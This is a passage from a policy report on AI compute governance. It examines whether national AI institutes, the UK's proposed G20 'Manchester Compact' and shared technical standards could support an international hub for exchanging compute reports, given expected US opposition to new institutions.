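The network of national AI institutes already has members that would be useful to a hub. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it consists of institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. All three countries in the example are therefore linked to it, Ireland through the EU, but China is not a member.

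Its members study how to test AI models, and in July 2026 they completed their first joint guidance. They could probably agree on how to count operations more easily than diplomats could. But a unit that receives compute reports needs legal powers, which the institutes may not have. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on the companies' goodwill. Giving the institute such powers might make companies less open with its researchers. A separate national unit could collect the reports and ask the institute for technical advice.

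### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the UK's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
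- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves beneficial purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four guardrails mentions compute reports or an international body to exchange them, so the proposal does not give a hub a mandate. Incident reports would reveal Orrin's run only if something went wrong with it. The guardrail on independent checks comes closest to covering compute reports, since experts might ask for compute records to test a developer's claims.

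Britain's first aim is agreement on technical standards, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on Politico's coverage. The report compares Burnham's plan with Gordon Brown's use of the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Brown's 2009 London summit set up the Financial Stability Board, so the G20 can create an international body without a treaty if its members want one.

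An international hub would need support from governments, but Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the United States planned to urge other members not to create new institutions for governing AI. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but an agreed statement against new bodies would give reluctant governments a reason to refuse to join a hub. The text from the September meeting, in the G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with AI's promise for productivity and growth. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

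Britain also has little to offer a hub yet. It intends to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it may enter negotiations without a domestic reporting duty for others to copy. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

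Technical standards could still make a hub easier to set up later. The institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. If later versions of those standards included a common method for counting a training run's operations, countries that collected compute reports could compare them from the start. Adopting a common method would not require a new institution, so the United States would have less reason to object.
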